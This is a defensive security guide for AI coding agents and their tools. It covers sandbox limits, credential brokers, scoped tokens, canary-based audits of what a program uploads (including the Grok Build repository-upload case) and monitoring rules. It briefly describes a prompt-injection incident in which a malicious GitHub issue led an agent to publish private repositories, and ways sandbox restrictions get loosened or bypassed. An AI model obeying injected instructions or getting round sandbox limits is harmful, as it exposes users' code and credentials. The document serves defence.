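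### File limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic warns that file limits and network limits are each weak without the other. If only the network is blocked, the converter can read the SSH key and write it into a shared folder, or change a file that another program will later run with a network connection. If only its file access is limited, the converter can still upload every contract it is allowed to read.

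Claude Code's sandbox sets environment variables that direct programs to a proxy, a local process that checks each destination. A program that ignores the variables still can't get out, because the operating system has removed the direct route. In OpenAI's early Windows sandbox, such a program could get out. The proxy normally checks only the destination's name, not the content, so allowing a site such as github.com permits uploads to anyone's account there, as the Nx attackers' method showed.

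### Common mistakes

The most common way to lose a container's protection is to mount the whole home directory. This puts the keys inside the container, so the converter can read them even if the container works perfectly. Making the mount read-only doesn't prevent that. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can send out anything available in a development container, including the login Codex stores there. The user should mount only the contracts folder and an output folder, and turn off the container's network.

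Passing the Docker socket into a container undoes the isolation, just as it does for a sandbox. Cursor's sample configuration for web projects contains the smaller mistake of letting sandboxed commands read and change `~/.docker`, which can hold registry logins. A project that only downloads public images doesn't need those logins.

Commands may also run unsandboxed because the sandbox failed to start. For example, Ubuntu 24.04 and later block a feature that bubblewrap needs until the user adds an exception. Claude Code then runs commands without a sandbox by default, as it always does on native Windows. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes it exit instead.

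Claude Code can also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. It often asks the user first, but it skips the prompt if an existing rule allows the command. A user who allowed every `curl` command to avoid prompts has therefore also allowed `curl` to run with full file and network access. The setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` turns these retries off.

Settings from one source can loosen limits set by another. Claude Code merges a company's list of readable paths with the user's own. If the company blocks reading of the home directory and a developer adds `~/.ssh` to `allowRead`, sandboxed commands can read the SSH keys again. The University of Vermont warns administrators about this and says that `allowRead` overrides `denyRead`. Under Anthropic's current rule, the narrower path takes precedence, which gives the same result here. The setting `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` makes Claude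 Code ignore the developer's additions. In Cursor, a project's settings can replace the user's choice of which files are readable, so a downloaded project can expose more files unless a team policy forbids it.

Having the agent try to read a harmless test file in a closed folder catches most of these mistakes. The agent has to run the command itself, because commands typed at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox. The converter needs its own test on the same file, because its server runs outside the sandbox and the shell test doesn't cover it.

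## How can a tool log in to a service without reading the password or key?

Unlike the document converter, many tools need a password or key to work. A tool that lists a team's bug reports on GitHub has to log in to the team's private repository, so it can't work in a sandbox that denies it every credential. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) analysed over 5,200 open-source MCP servers and found that 88% needed credentials.

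A third-party tool can log in through a credential broker, a trusted process that adds the real password or key to a request after the request leaves the tool's sandbox. The tool can then use the account without holding the password or key. Most tools still use simpler methods that give them the password or key directly.

### Four ways to supply a secret

The simplest way to store a secret is in a file in the home directory. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's machine, keeps the tokens for all connected services in one file, which every skill can read, according to Auth0. A calendar skill can therefore take the GitHub token. Secrets in files are also easy to steal in bulk. According to figures cited in *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), the Nx attackers collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Users also publish such files by accident. Ganesan cites a survey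 that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid.

An environment variable lets the launcher give each tool only its own key. Astrix found that 79% of API keys reached MCP servers through environment variables. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) notes that the tool still holds the real key, and so does every program it starts, unless something removes the variable first. The key may also be on disk, because it often comes from the agent's configuration file, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025).

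The company VSHN reduces this risk by limiting what the key can do. Its *Sandboxing AI Sessions* describes a setup in which nono reads a GitHub token from the system keychain and passes it to the sandbox as `GH_TOKEN`. The token is read-only and covers only selected repositories. But the same settings let sandboxed programs read `~/.config/gh`, where GitHub's command-line program may keep a broader token. Anyone copying this setup should remove access to that directory.

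A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use a credential stolen from the tool. A trusted program logs in with the long-lived password or key, asks the service for a token that covers one task and soon expires, and gives the tool only that token. OAuth, a standard for granting limited access to an account, can work this way, but many OAuth logins also produce a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens for much longer. If the tool also stores the refresh token, the access token's short expiry gives little protection.

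The Cloud Security Alliance recommends tokens that expire when the task ends, because a standard 15-minute token stays valid for 13 minutes after a two-minute task. It estimates that 100 agents would leave 21,666 hours of such exposure a day. That estimate is too high because it assumes each agent completes 1,000 two-minute tasks a day, which would take 33 hours. Thirteen minutes is still long enough for a script that uses a token as soon as it finds one, so the token's rights have to be narrow too.

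| Way | What the tool can read | What a thief gains | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| File in the home directory | The real secret, and often other tools' secrets | The account's or token's full rights, until someone cancels the secret | Nothing extra |
| Environment variable | The real secret | The same, but usually for fewer accounts | A launcher that sets the variable for one tool |
| Short-lived token for one task | The token | Limited rights until the token expires | A service that issues such tokens, and a trusted program to request them |
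| Credential broker | A stand-in value | Use of the account through the broker, within its rules | A proxy, a policy and a compatible protocol |

Many tools can't use short-lived tokens because the services they connect to don't support OAuth. Skverer found that 53% of the open-source servers relied on long-lived keys or tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. OAuth is more common among remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live remote servers and found that 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used static tokens or keys.

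### How nono's broker handles a request

The project page of nolabs-ai's *nono* gives an example policy for `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. The policy lets `gh` read the issues (bug reports and similar discussions) of one repository. A request goes through these steps:

1. The user stores the real GitHub token in the system keychain or a password manager. The policy names the service and the requests that `gh` may make.
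2. nono starts a proxy outside the sandbox, which loads the token into its memory. When the agent calls `gh`, nono starts it in a separate sandbox with a stand-in value in `GH_TOKEN`. According to the documentation of nono's proxy, a program confined this way can connect only to the proxy's port on the same machine.
3. `gh` prepares an ordinary request to `api.github.com`, with the stand-in where the token belongs, and sends it through the proxy.
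4. The proxy checks that the policy allows this destination. It also has to decrypt the request to see the rest of it, so it presents `gh` with its own certificate for `api.github.com`. nono creates a new certificate authority for each session to sign these certificates.
5. The proxy checks the stand-in, the method and the path. In the example, it accepts only `GET` requests, which read data, under `/repos/nolabs-ai/nono/issues/`.
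6. The proxy replaces the stand-in with the real token and sends the request to GitHub over a new encrypted connection.
7. GitHub's reply returns through the proxy to `gh`, which prints the result for the agent.

If the proxy can't find the real token, it refuses the request. According to nono's source code, this prevents an agent from substituting its own credential.

| Program | Stand-in | Real token | Content of the request and reply |
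|---|---|---|---|
| `gh` | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent | Only if the policy gives it one | No | The command it ran and what `gh` printed |
| Proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes, after decrypting it |
| GitHub | No | Yes | Yes |

GitHub doesn't accept the stand-in credential, so a thief who copies it to another computer can't log in with it. Help Net Security's *Nono* reports that a tool's authority also expires when the call finishes. The agent can't change the policy, so even if it is manipulated, it can ask for `gh` but can't add another repository to the list.

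Anthropic recommends the same arrangement for high-security deployments, and Docker Sandboxes includes a similar broker. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how users approve the domains that may receive each credential when they install an outside extension. It also covers services that return the secret in a reply, for example in an error message that repeats the request. Docker's proxy searches replies for user-defined secrets and masks them in their original form and some common encodings. It can miss a secret split across several fields, and it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages.

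### A test of another broker

In September 2026, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI (*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*). They ran code in the broker's sandbox and searched for the credential in environment variables, 12 common file locations, the request headers visible to the code, and the replies from three services that return whatever they receive. They did not find it in any of these places, yet a request to GitHub succeeded with a login that the code had never held. All 16 checks had the expected result.

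A seventeenth request failed without leaking the key. The broker put the key in a request header, but the service expected it in the web address and rejected the request. The 16 checks show that the basic mechanism can work, but they covered only one product, so they are weak evidence about brokers in general. The tests also didn't cover redirects to other sites or a compromised destination.

### What a stolen GitHub token allows

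GitHub offers "classic" tokens with broad permissions and "fine-grained" tokens that the user can limit to certain repositories and actions. For a tool that lists bug reports, the user can choose one repository, grant read access to its issues, and set an expiry date. The table compares the theft of that token with that of a classic token that has the `repo` permission, based on GitHub (2022) and GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*.

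| | Classic token with `repo` | Fine-grained token for one repository's issues |
|---|---|---|
| Private repositories exposed | Every one the user can reach | One |
| What the thief can read there | Code, issues and other data | Issues and basic details of the repository |
| What the thief can change | Code and issues, wherever the user can | Nothing |
| When it stops working | Possibly never, while someone keeps using it | On a date the user sets; links that pre-fill the form default to 30 days |
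| Where the thief can use it | On any computer | On any computer |

Both tokens can also read public repositories, as anyone can. A tool that works on source code needs read access to the repository's contents, so a thief who stole its token could copy the code and any old passwords in its history. A classic token would also let the thief add malicious code to every project the user can change.

Restricting a token's permissions can limit the damage from an attack even when the token isn't stolen. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to read the user's private repositories and post their contents publicly. The agent was using GitHub's MCP server with a token that covered everything the user could access. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak, because the agent couldn't have read the private ones.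 Keeping the original token in a broker wouldn't have helped if the broker allowed every GitHub request.

Narrow rights don't fix the problem in the last row of the table. A technique called DPoP ties a token to a key held by the program that requested it, so a copy of the token is useless without the key. Ganesan proposes keeping such keys in a computer's secure hardware and having a person sign a statement of what the agent may do with them. Nobody has built the full system yet. Services would also have to accept it, whereas a broker works with the tokens they already issue.

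### Misusing an account through the broker

A broker hides the password or key from the tool, but the tool can still use the account. Even with a broker, `postmark-mcp` could have copied every email without seeing the user's Postmark key, unless the proxy checked each message's recipients.

An outsider can exploit an honest tool in the same way by manipulating the agent that calls it. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that OAuth has the same limitation, since it checks that a token is valid and has the right permissions but not that the agent is using them for the right purpose. Kenney and colleagues rated several risks on a scale up to 25, before and after adding their broker. The risk of code finding a credential fell from 20 to 4, while the risk from an account with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, but the difference makes sense because moving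 a key doesn't change what it can do.

The broker can still limit the damage. In the healthcare system described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), the proxy restricts the frequency, destination and size of an agent's requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can misuse the accounts within those limits but can't steal the keys for later use.

### The broker as a target

The real secrets still have to be stored somewhere, and a broker may keep them in one place. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which supplies credentials to OpenClaw agents, can store its key in `~/.nemoclaw/credentials.json`, according to NVIDIA (2026). An unsandboxed tool can read that file. Docker normally uses the system keychain, but on a Linux machine without one it saves secrets in a file under `~/.config/com.docker.sandboxes`. The deny list should include both locations.

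Brokers that run on a server have the same problem on a larger scale. Permit.io's gateway stores credentials in plain text unless the operator turns on its key vault, according to the guide *Credentials & Connections*. In June 2024, the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets stored for its hosted applications and told affected users to replace them, as Kenney and colleagues recount.

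Programs that the broker runs need write protection, just as hooks and shell startup files do. Docker's broker can fetch a secret by running a helper command outside the sandbox, so Docker tells users to keep helpers and their settings out of any folder that a sandbox can write to.

### Connections that a broker can't handle

nono's proxy can replace a secret only in a request it can decrypt. Some programs accept only a particular certificate and reject the one the proxy presents. nono then drops the connection and records the failure, so the tool stops working but doesn't bypass the check. The decrypted connections also have to use HTTP/1.1, an older version of the web's protocol. Docker doesn't add secrets to unencrypted HTTP requests at all.

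Some cloud services require the client to sign each request with the secret key rather than send the key, so the proxy can't just swap one piece of text for another. Alibaba Cloud's *Configure credential injection for Agent Sandbox egress traffic* describes a proxy that recalculates the signature, although it doesn't support two of the company's own signature types.

Databases usually need a different kind of broker. Infisical offers one in which the AI agent connects to a port on its own machine and a gateway logs in to the database. For SSH, Docker can connect the sandbox to the user's SSH agent. This keeps the key hidden but still lets a malicious tool log in, so users should turn the connection off for tools that don't need it.

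### Services without narrow permissions

GitHub's fine-grained tokens can't access its package registry or its Checks API, which reports test results, and a single token can't cover several organisations. A tool that needs any of these may need a classic token. Many smaller services offer only one key with all of the account's permissions.

A broker can allow fewer actions than the key does. For example, fnox, a program for managing secrets, has an example rule that adds a GitHub token only to `GET`, `POST` and `PATCH` requests for repositories under one account. Under this rule, the tool can't use the token to delete a repository, even if the token permits it. But the rule applies only to requests that pass through the broker, so a thief who gets the real token can still do everything it permits.

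Such rules work poorly if a service accepts every operation at one address, as GitHub's GraphQL interface does, because reading and writing then use the same method and path. `gh` uses that interface for many commands, so anyone adapting nono's example should check that the necessary commands still work and that the forbidden ones fail.

The safest alternative is often a second account on the service that can access only the data the tool needs. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing. For a database, the user can create a login that can read two tables and change nothing. These limits still apply if the tool misuses the broker or someone steals the password.

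## How can you find out what a program that works locally sends out?

A tester can check a maker's claim that its program works locally by decrypting and reading everything the program sends. Credential brokers use the same technique, because they have to decrypt a tool's request before they can add the real key. The best time for this check is during the trial run on a virtual machine, before the program gets any real files.

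In a basic audit, the tester runs the program with the network disconnected, plants canaries (unique marker strings) both in files the program should read and in files it should not, records its traffic through a decrypting proxy, and checks whether uploads grow with the amount of data.

The document converter is easy to test because its maker says it processes files on the device, so no part of a contract should leave the device. The tester should start the converter from the command line or with a small local test client. If an agent ran it, the agent would send the converted text to the model provider, and that upload would be hard to tell apart from one made by the converter.

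### Cut the network

The tester installs the converter, disconnects the virtual machine from the network and converts a clean PDF, a scanned page, an old Word file and a damaged file. If each file gives the same result as it does online, the conversion doesn't depend on a remote server. If only the scanned page fails, the converter may send scans to an outside text-recognition service, or it may just need to download a model once.

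If the converter works offline, it doesn't need to send anything, but it could still upload a copy of each contract whenever it has a connection. Some programs save reports while offline and send them later, so the tester should start recording network traffic before reconnecting the machine, and look for new files in the converter's settings and cache folders.

The tester needs to record the installation separately, because the malicious Nx versions and mcp-server-pg both collected data while they were being installed. They can restore a copy of the virtual machine saved before the installation and reinstall the converter with the proxy running.

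### Plant canaries

Each canary should be a different random string, so that finding one in the traffic identifies the file it came from.

| Where the tester puts the canary | What it means if the string leaves the machine |
|---|---|
| Text of the contract to convert | The converter uploads the documents it processes |
| The contract's file name and author field | It sends details about documents, perhaps in usage statistics |
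| A damaged document | Its error reports include the user's text |
| Another contract in the same folder | It sends files that nobody asked it to convert |
| A fake key in `~/.ssh` and a fake `.env` file | It collects credentials |
| An environment variable | It sends its environment, perhaps in a crash report |

The usual file limits should be off during this test, because they would block the reads that the canaries are meant to detect. Some of the fake keys should also use a real service's key format. A program might mask strings it recognises as keys and let others through, so an invented format tests only part of its behaviour.

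The converter may have opened the file containing a canary even if the canary never appears in the traffic. The file records from `strace` or Process Monitor can show whether it did.

### Decrypt the traffic

Most programs encrypt their connections with TLS, the protocol that protects HTTPS. An ordinary recording of the network then gives the destinations and the amount of data, but not the contents. A decrypting proxy gets the contents in the same way as nono's broker. With mitmproxy, a free one, the steps are:

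1. On its first run, mitmproxy creates a private certificate authority, which can sign certificates for any website. The tester adds it to the authorities that the virtual machine trusts.
2. The tester sets environment variables that direct the converter's traffic to the proxy. A firewall outside the virtual machine blocks and logs every other outgoing connection, because a program can ignore the variables.
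3. When the converter contacts its maker's server and accepts the proxy's certificate, the proxy saves the decrypted request before forwarding it.
4. The tester unpacks any compressed data in the saved requests and searches for the canaries.

Unpacking matters because compression changes the text, so a plain search of a compressed archive, such as a zip file, will usually miss a canary inside it. Before trusting a clean result, the tester should send a canary through the proxy by hand, once as plain text and once in an archive, and check that the search finds it both times.

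### Change the amount of data

Let *U* be the number of bytes that leave the machine in one run, *D* the size of the documents to convert, and *F* the size of the other files within the converter's reach. Roughly,

*U* ≈ *a* + *bD* + *cF*.

Here *a* is traffic that stays the same in every run, such as a check for updates. The tester finds *b* by making the documents much larger while leaving the other files unchanged, and finds *c* by doing the reverse. For a converter that works locally, *b* and *c* should both be close to zero.

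Suppose a run with a 1 MB contract uploads 50 KB, and a run with a 100 MB contract uploads 40 MB. Then *b* is about 0.4, and the converter probably sends a compressed copy of each document. Random content gives a clearer result because it hardly compresses. If *c* is above zero, the converter is sending files unrelated to the task.

This works even on traffic the tester can't decrypt, because encryption barely changes the size of a large file. But a password or a client's name is too small to stand out among ordinary traffic, so the audit also needs canaries. Background traffic varies, so the tester needs to repeat each run a few times.

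### How a researcher tested Grok Build

In July 2026, a researcher used canaries, a decrypting proxy and a series of increasingly large projects to test Grok Build, which is xAI's own coding agent rather than an add-on to one. Cutting the network would have been pointless because the model normally runs on xAI's servers, and any file the agent reads for it has to go there. The researcher therefore tested whether Grok Build sent anything beyond the files the agent read.

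xAI had promised much less. According to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, its marketing claimed "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session". That can't be literally true of an agent that gives code to a remote model.

*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes a test of version 0.2.93 on a Mac with an ordinary consumer login. Grok Build accepted the certificate of the proxy, mitmproxy, which logged each request's destination, size and server response, and saved the contents of requests to xAI. All the secrets in the test files were fake, and each file had its own marker.

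The traffic went through two channels, one for requests to the model and one for archives sent to xAI for storage. The program named the archives' destination as `grok-code-session-traces`, a container for files on Google's cloud storage service.

When Grok Build read a `.env` file, it sent the fake API key and database password to the model unmasked. Any cloud agent may do this with a file it opens, unless something filters out secrets first. But Grok Build also put the same text in an archive for the storage channel, which wasn't necessary for the model to answer.

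cereblab then planted a canary in a file of a real project, and told Grok Build to reply "OK" and open no files. Grok Build uploaded a Git bundle, which is a single file that packs up a repository with its history. cereblab took the 152 KB bundle from the saved traffic and unpacked it with Git's ordinary `clone` command. It contained 47 files and four saved versions of the project, and the canary was in its file, unchanged. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

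In a separate run with nearly the same instruction, cereblab had found no marker from an unopened file in the requests to the model. That result was correct but covered only one of the two channels. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) points out that the capture doesn't show the model disobeying. The program around the model made the upload, and an instruction in a prompt has no effect on that code.

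### The 12 GB test

To find out how large the uploads would get, cereblab tried repositories of about 64 MB, 600 MB, 3 GB and 12 GB, all filled with random data. In the 12 GB run, the model channel carried 192 KB in five requests. The storage channel carried 5.10 GiB, nearly all of it in 73 pieces of about 75 MB, and xAI's server accepted every piece.

cereblab stopped the recording while the uploads were still going, so the test shows that at least 5.10 GiB left, and not that the whole 12 GB did. Partway through, the account reached its limit for free use of the model. The uploads continued, so they didn't depend on the model answering.

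Many reports repeated the ratio between the two channels, about 27,800 to one, but a larger repository or a longer recording would have raised it. The 192 KB is only what reached the model. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes it as what the coding task required, but cereblab hadn't kept the prompt for that session, so the figure doesn't show that. The comparison still rules out one innocent explanation, that the model needed the files. Nobody can compress 5 GiB of random data into 192 KB, so the model never received most of what Grok Build uploaded.

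cereblab didn't unpack those 73 pieces, and their contents can't be determined from the volume. Some may have repeated the same files, since another user's logs show Grok Build preparing a snapshot before and after each turn. The two small bundles prove that unread files left the machine, while the 12 GB run shows that uploads on the same channel reached gigabytes. The logs for the three smaller repositories in the series no longer exist, so their results rest on what cereblab saw at the time.

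### A count that missed the uploads

cereblab had at first concluded that the large uploads failed and that Grok Build then deleted the archives from the disk. The evidence was a reading from `nettop`, a macOS program that counts network traffic for each process. For the Grok Build process it came to less than 1 MB.

That count missed the uploads because a separate process coordinated them and some of the data went directly to Google's storage addresses. Counting only the traffic to xAI would have missed that data too. cereblab withdrew the conclusion after the proxy recorded the uploads.

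In an earlier draft, cereblab made the opposite mistake of treating an emptied upload folder as proof that the archives had been sent. Grok Build saves archives in `~/.grok/upload_queue` before sending them, but this folder also empties when the program stops trying to upload an archive and discards it.

The tester should count all traffic that leaves the converter's virtual machine, whichever process sends it and wherever it goes. If the converter starts a helper program for old Word files, the helper could easily upload data that a count of the main process's traffic would miss.

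### What the test proved

| Claim about Grok Build 0.2.93 | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It sent files it had not read for the model | Canaries recovered from the bundles of two projects | Proved |
| Uploads could reach several gigabytes | 5.10 GiB in the proxy's log | Proved, up to the point where the recording stopped |
| xAI stored the data | Its server accepted the uploads, and their labels named a storage location | Proved |
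| It sent files that Git was not tracking | One user's report and another user's log | Plausible |
| xAI trained models on the data | None | Not tested |
| People at xAI read the data | None | Not tested |

A tester can see what the program sends but not what the server does with it, so the evidence for storage is less direct than the evidence for sending. xAI removed most of the doubt about storage when it promised to delete the data it had kept.

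The table's entry on untracked files matters to anyone who ran Grok Build outside a project folder. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who ran it in a home directory and reported seeing it upload SSH keys, a password database, photos and videos. A Git bundle contains only what Git has recorded, so it wouldn't normally include such files, but the program also had code to archive the whole workspace. A user named wetlink, commenting on cereblab's report, found 339 such archives in Grok Build's logs, including some from a session that treated the entire home directory as the project. The logs show only that the program queued these archives, which is weaker evidence than a recorded upload.

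The Hacker News writes that the bundle left out files that Git was ignoring and nobody had ever committed. Git bundles do work this way, but that doesn't show what the archives actually contained, and cereblab didn't test ignored files. Someone who used the affected version in a folder with secrets should assume that the program may have uploaded them.

The reason for the uploads is also unclear. Musk said that keeping some data helps with debugging. Gergely, in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, replies that Git history and `.env` files are no use for that, and guesses that a few engineers wanted to make their debugging easier. The uploads were encrypted in transit over HTTPS, and cereblab needed the proxy to read them. Gergely calls them unencrypted, which confuses encryption with masking. Grok Build failed to mask the secrets before sending them.

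### Do other coding agents do the same?

cereblab also compared Grok Build with its rivals. As The Hacker News reports, Claude Code and Codex uploaded no repository bundle. Gemini uploaded none while idle, but it reached a usage limit before it could finish a realistic task.

The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run largely by software, made a newer comparison in October 2026. It tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's command-line agent three times each, with canaries in four places. None of the nine runs sent a canary or anything with the signature of a Git bundle. The only large upload outside the model channel was about 400 KB of usage measurements from Codex, which included the measurements' names but no file contents.

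The site's claim covers only one prompt on one machine with the default settings, and nobody seems to have repeated the test. Its results agree with cereblab's, though, so probably only Grok Build uploaded the whole repository. The other agents still send the files they open to a remote model, and over a few weeks of work that could be most of a project.

### How xAI stopped the uploads without an update

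On 13 July 2026, the day after the report came out, the uploads stopped. cereblab ran the same copy of version 0.2.93 six more times and recorded no requests on the storage channel. The program fetches its settings from xAI's server, which had started to return `disable_codebase_upload: true` and `trace_upload_enabled: false`. The developer Peter Dedene saw the first setting on another account, according to The Hacker News.

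A vendor can use such a remote switch to stop a harmful behaviour within hours, and later to restart it. The upload code was still in version 0.2.99. Pinning the version protects the user from a bad update but not from a change to the switch, which leaves the program file as it was. An audit of such a program shows only what it did under the settings its server sent that day.

User settings can also be misleading. For example, cereblab found that Grok Build uploaded the whole repository even with its "Improve the model" setting off. xAI later recommended the `/privacy` command, but that controlled how long xAI kept data, not what the program sent.

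wetlink tested the settings in Grok Build's configuration file and found that `disable_codebase_upload = true` blocked the repository uploads even when other settings forced uploads on. wetlink also reported that two other settings did nothing, and then corrected this. Environment variables left over on the test machine had overridden them. In Grok Build, environment variables take priority over the configuration file, which takes priority over the server. A user who relies on a local setting should therefore test it with a canary, in a clean environment, and again after each update.

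### The released source code

xAI published Grok Build's source code on 15 July. Willison found remnants of the upload code in it, but the function that uploads a session's data just returned a fixed error. In October, The Stochastic Parrot searched a later state of the code and found the same error, and no mention of Git bundles or of the `disable_codebase_upload` setting.

This is good evidence about the published code, but users who download the finished program have to trust that xAI built it from the same files. They can avoid this by building the program themselves. Reading all the code is harder, since it runs to 844,530 lines by Willison's count. xAI published it in a single step, so there was no history showing when the uploads began or who added them. Gergely reports that the project's automated tests didn't compile at first.

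Grok Build still included some kind of upload in September. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.20* (2026) lists a change to "trace uploads", which the program makes at the end of each turn. When a user runs Grok Build for a single task without a conversation, it now allows at least about 150 seconds for these uploads to finish before it exits. The release notes don't specify what a trace contains, and nobody has published a capture of this version like cereblab's. It would be worth making one with the proxy left on for several minutes after the answer appears.

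IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company Claroc found more than 35,000 apps made with Grok Build that anyone could open without signing in. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026), says Claroc blamed the way users share finished apps through web links. Those users had published the apps, whether or not they understood who could see them, so this is a separate problem and not evidence that the repository uploads had resumed.

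### What an audit can miss

Programs that accept only a particular certificate will refuse mitmproxy's, just as they refuse nono's. Apps often use this restriction, called certificate pinning, to protect users from attackers. A program may also refuse the certificate because it doesn't recognize the authority that issued it. Programs written in Node, Python or Java often use their own list of trusted authorities instead of the system's, so the tester has to add the proxy's authority there too. If the program does pin its certificate, the tester can still record where it sends data and how much it sends. A skilled tester may be able to modify the program so that it records its data before encrypting it, but that takes far more work than most users will put into choosing a converter.

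A program may also encrypt a file itself before sending it. The proxy then removes only the outer layer of encryption, and a search for the canary fails because the bytes inside are unreadable. The volume test still works. If a converter sends an unreadable block that grows with the size of the contract, its maker should explain why, and the user can reasonably reject the converter without knowing what the block contains.

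Data can also leave by a route that a web proxy doesn't cover. For example, a program can send data a few characters at a time in the names it looks up in the domain-name system, which computers use to find each other's addresses. Somebody who reads the firewall's log and a full recording of the virtual machine's network traffic can spot this.

Delayed and conditional uploads are the hardest to find. The fake cryptocurrency servers acted soon after launch, which an ordinary test would have caught, but they could have waited a month. A malicious converter might act only on a computer that belongs to a certain company, or stay inactive when it detects a virtual machine. Legitimate programs also send some data only under certain conditions, such as an error report after a crash. The tester can leave the recording on overnight, move the computer's clock forward, crash the program on purpose and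 test it both signed in and signed out. These measures catch more uploads, but no number of clean runs can prove that a program will never send anything.

The user doesn't need that proof for the converter, though. If it worked with the network cut, the user can keep the network cut permanently, and then neither a hidden condition nor a remote switch will let it upload a contract itself. An agent like Grok Build needs the network when it uses a remote model, and so does a tool whose job is to reach an online service. Those programs need another audit after each update, and monitoring in between.

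## How can uploads be watched and stopped in daily use?

The document converter can stay disconnected if it works offline, but a tool that lists bug reports on GitHub needs the network every time it runs. Users can monitor such a tool by recording what it sends, setting rules that raise an alert, and sending its connections through a proxy that accepts only approved destinations. This is harder than a one-time audit because users have to spot one bad upload among thousands of ordinary connections that carry real data.

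### What each monitor records

A monitor on the user's machine can identify the program behind a connection. A monitor elsewhere on the network usually can't, but it is harder for a malicious tool to switch off.

Linux's eBPF feature lets the kernel run small programs on chosen events, such as when a process opens a file. The open-source monitor Tetragon uses eBPF to record process starts, and users can add policies to record file opens and network connections as well.

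On macOS, security software receives these events through Apple's Endpoint Security interface, and the built-in command `eslogger` prints them. Endpoint Security doesn't cover ordinary internet connections, so a Mac also needs a firewall such as LuLu to show which program is trying to connect.

Microsoft's free monitor Sysmon gets part of its data from Event Tracing for Windows (ETW), a stream of events from the kernel and other components. Sysmon doesn't record ordinary file reads, but Windows can audit those separately for files the user selects.

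| Where it records | Maintained tool | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux machine (eBPF) | Tetragon | Process starts; file opens and connections if the user adds policies | The contents of encrypted uploads |
| Mac (Endpoint Security) | `eslogger` | Process starts and file opens | Internet connections |
| Windows machine (ETW) | Sysmon | Process starts, connections and name lookups | Ordinary file reads, and the size of uploads |
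| Name lookups | Pi-hole | Which device looked up which name | The program, connections to numeric addresses, and encrypted lookups sent elsewhere |
| Firewall | OPNsense | Destinations and byte counts | The program, and the contents of encrypted uploads |
| Decrypting proxy | mitmproxy | Whole requests and replies | Programs that reject its certificate, and data a program encrypted beforehand |

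A proxy gives the most detail. Zhang and colleagues built one into the sandbox they used to test agents with real MCP servers. It recorded the servers' requests to outside services, including the login steps and the values the tools passed.

A program may open a file and never send it, so a record of file access doesn't prove an upload. A tool's connection record can also show nothing suspicious when the agent sends the tool's output elsewhere.

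### Linking a connection to a tool

Tools often start other programs, and a connection record may list only the last one. Suppose the agent starts the bug-report tool as process 4100. The tool starts a shell, process 4108, which starts the download program `curl` as process 4109. A firewall alert identifies only `curl`, which developers use routinely. Process-start records list each process's parent, so an investigator can trace 4109 back through 4108 to the tool.

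The monitor has to save these links when each process starts, because if the shell exits before `curl`, the operating system gives `curl` a new parent and the link to the shell is lost. Operating systems also reuse process numbers, so Tetragon and Sysmon give each process a separate, unique identifier.

Running each tool under its own account or in its own container is often simpler. On Linux, the user can also start the tool in its own control group, which its child processes normally join automatically. All connections from that account, container or group then count as the tool's.

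Neither method works if the tool gets an unrelated program to make the connection. It might use Docker to start a container, or write a hook that the agent runs the next day. The monitor should also record changes to hooks, startup files and the agent's settings.

### Rules that raise an alert

| Rule | Example it could catch | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A tool connects to a host for the first time | mcp-server-pg posting identity data to its collection address | The tool's maker moves a service to a new address |
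| A tool declared offline makes any connection | A converter uploading contracts | A licence check or a search for updates |
| A tool opens a credential file shortly before it sends data | The Nx script collecting keys and posting them to GitHub | A Git or cloud program logging in normally |
| A tool uploads far more than the task's input | Grok Build's multi-gigabyte uploads | A backup or a large attachment |
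| Anyone uses a canary credential | A thief trying out stolen keys | A security scanner testing keys it finds |

The rule for offline tools is the easiest to apply, because they should make no connections. The file rule needs a time limit. Sixty seconds is a reasonable start, but an attacker can wait longer, and a longer limit produces more false alarms. For the size rule, the user might limit the bug-report tool to 1 MB per task, since a search request is seldom more than a few kilobytes.

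A canary credential triggers an alert from outside the machine. Canarytokens, a free service from the security company Thinkst, issues AWS keys that give access to nothing. If someone tries to log in with one, the service notifies the key's owner. This works even if every monitor missed the upload, but the alert may come weeks after the theft, and a careful thief may recognise the key and not use it.

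None of these rules would reliably have caught postmark-mcp, because its blind copies left in emails it was supposed to send.

### How many alerts are false

Even a fairly accurate rule can produce too many alerts to read. As an illustration, suppose a team's tools make 10,000 harmless connections a day, and a rule wrongly flags 0.5% of them:

10,000 × 0.005 = 50 false alerts a day.

Fifty false alerts a day take more than four hours to check at five minutes each. If there is also one real upload a day and the rule always catches it, only one alert in 51 is real. Real uploads should be much rarer than that, so the team might check false alerts for months before finding a real one.

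Requiring two signals at once can help a lot. Suppose the team wants an alert only when a tool connects to a new host and has also just opened a credential file, and that the file signal wrongly fires on 1% of harmless connections. If the two signals are independent, the team can multiply the rates:

10,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.5 false alerts a day, or one every two days.

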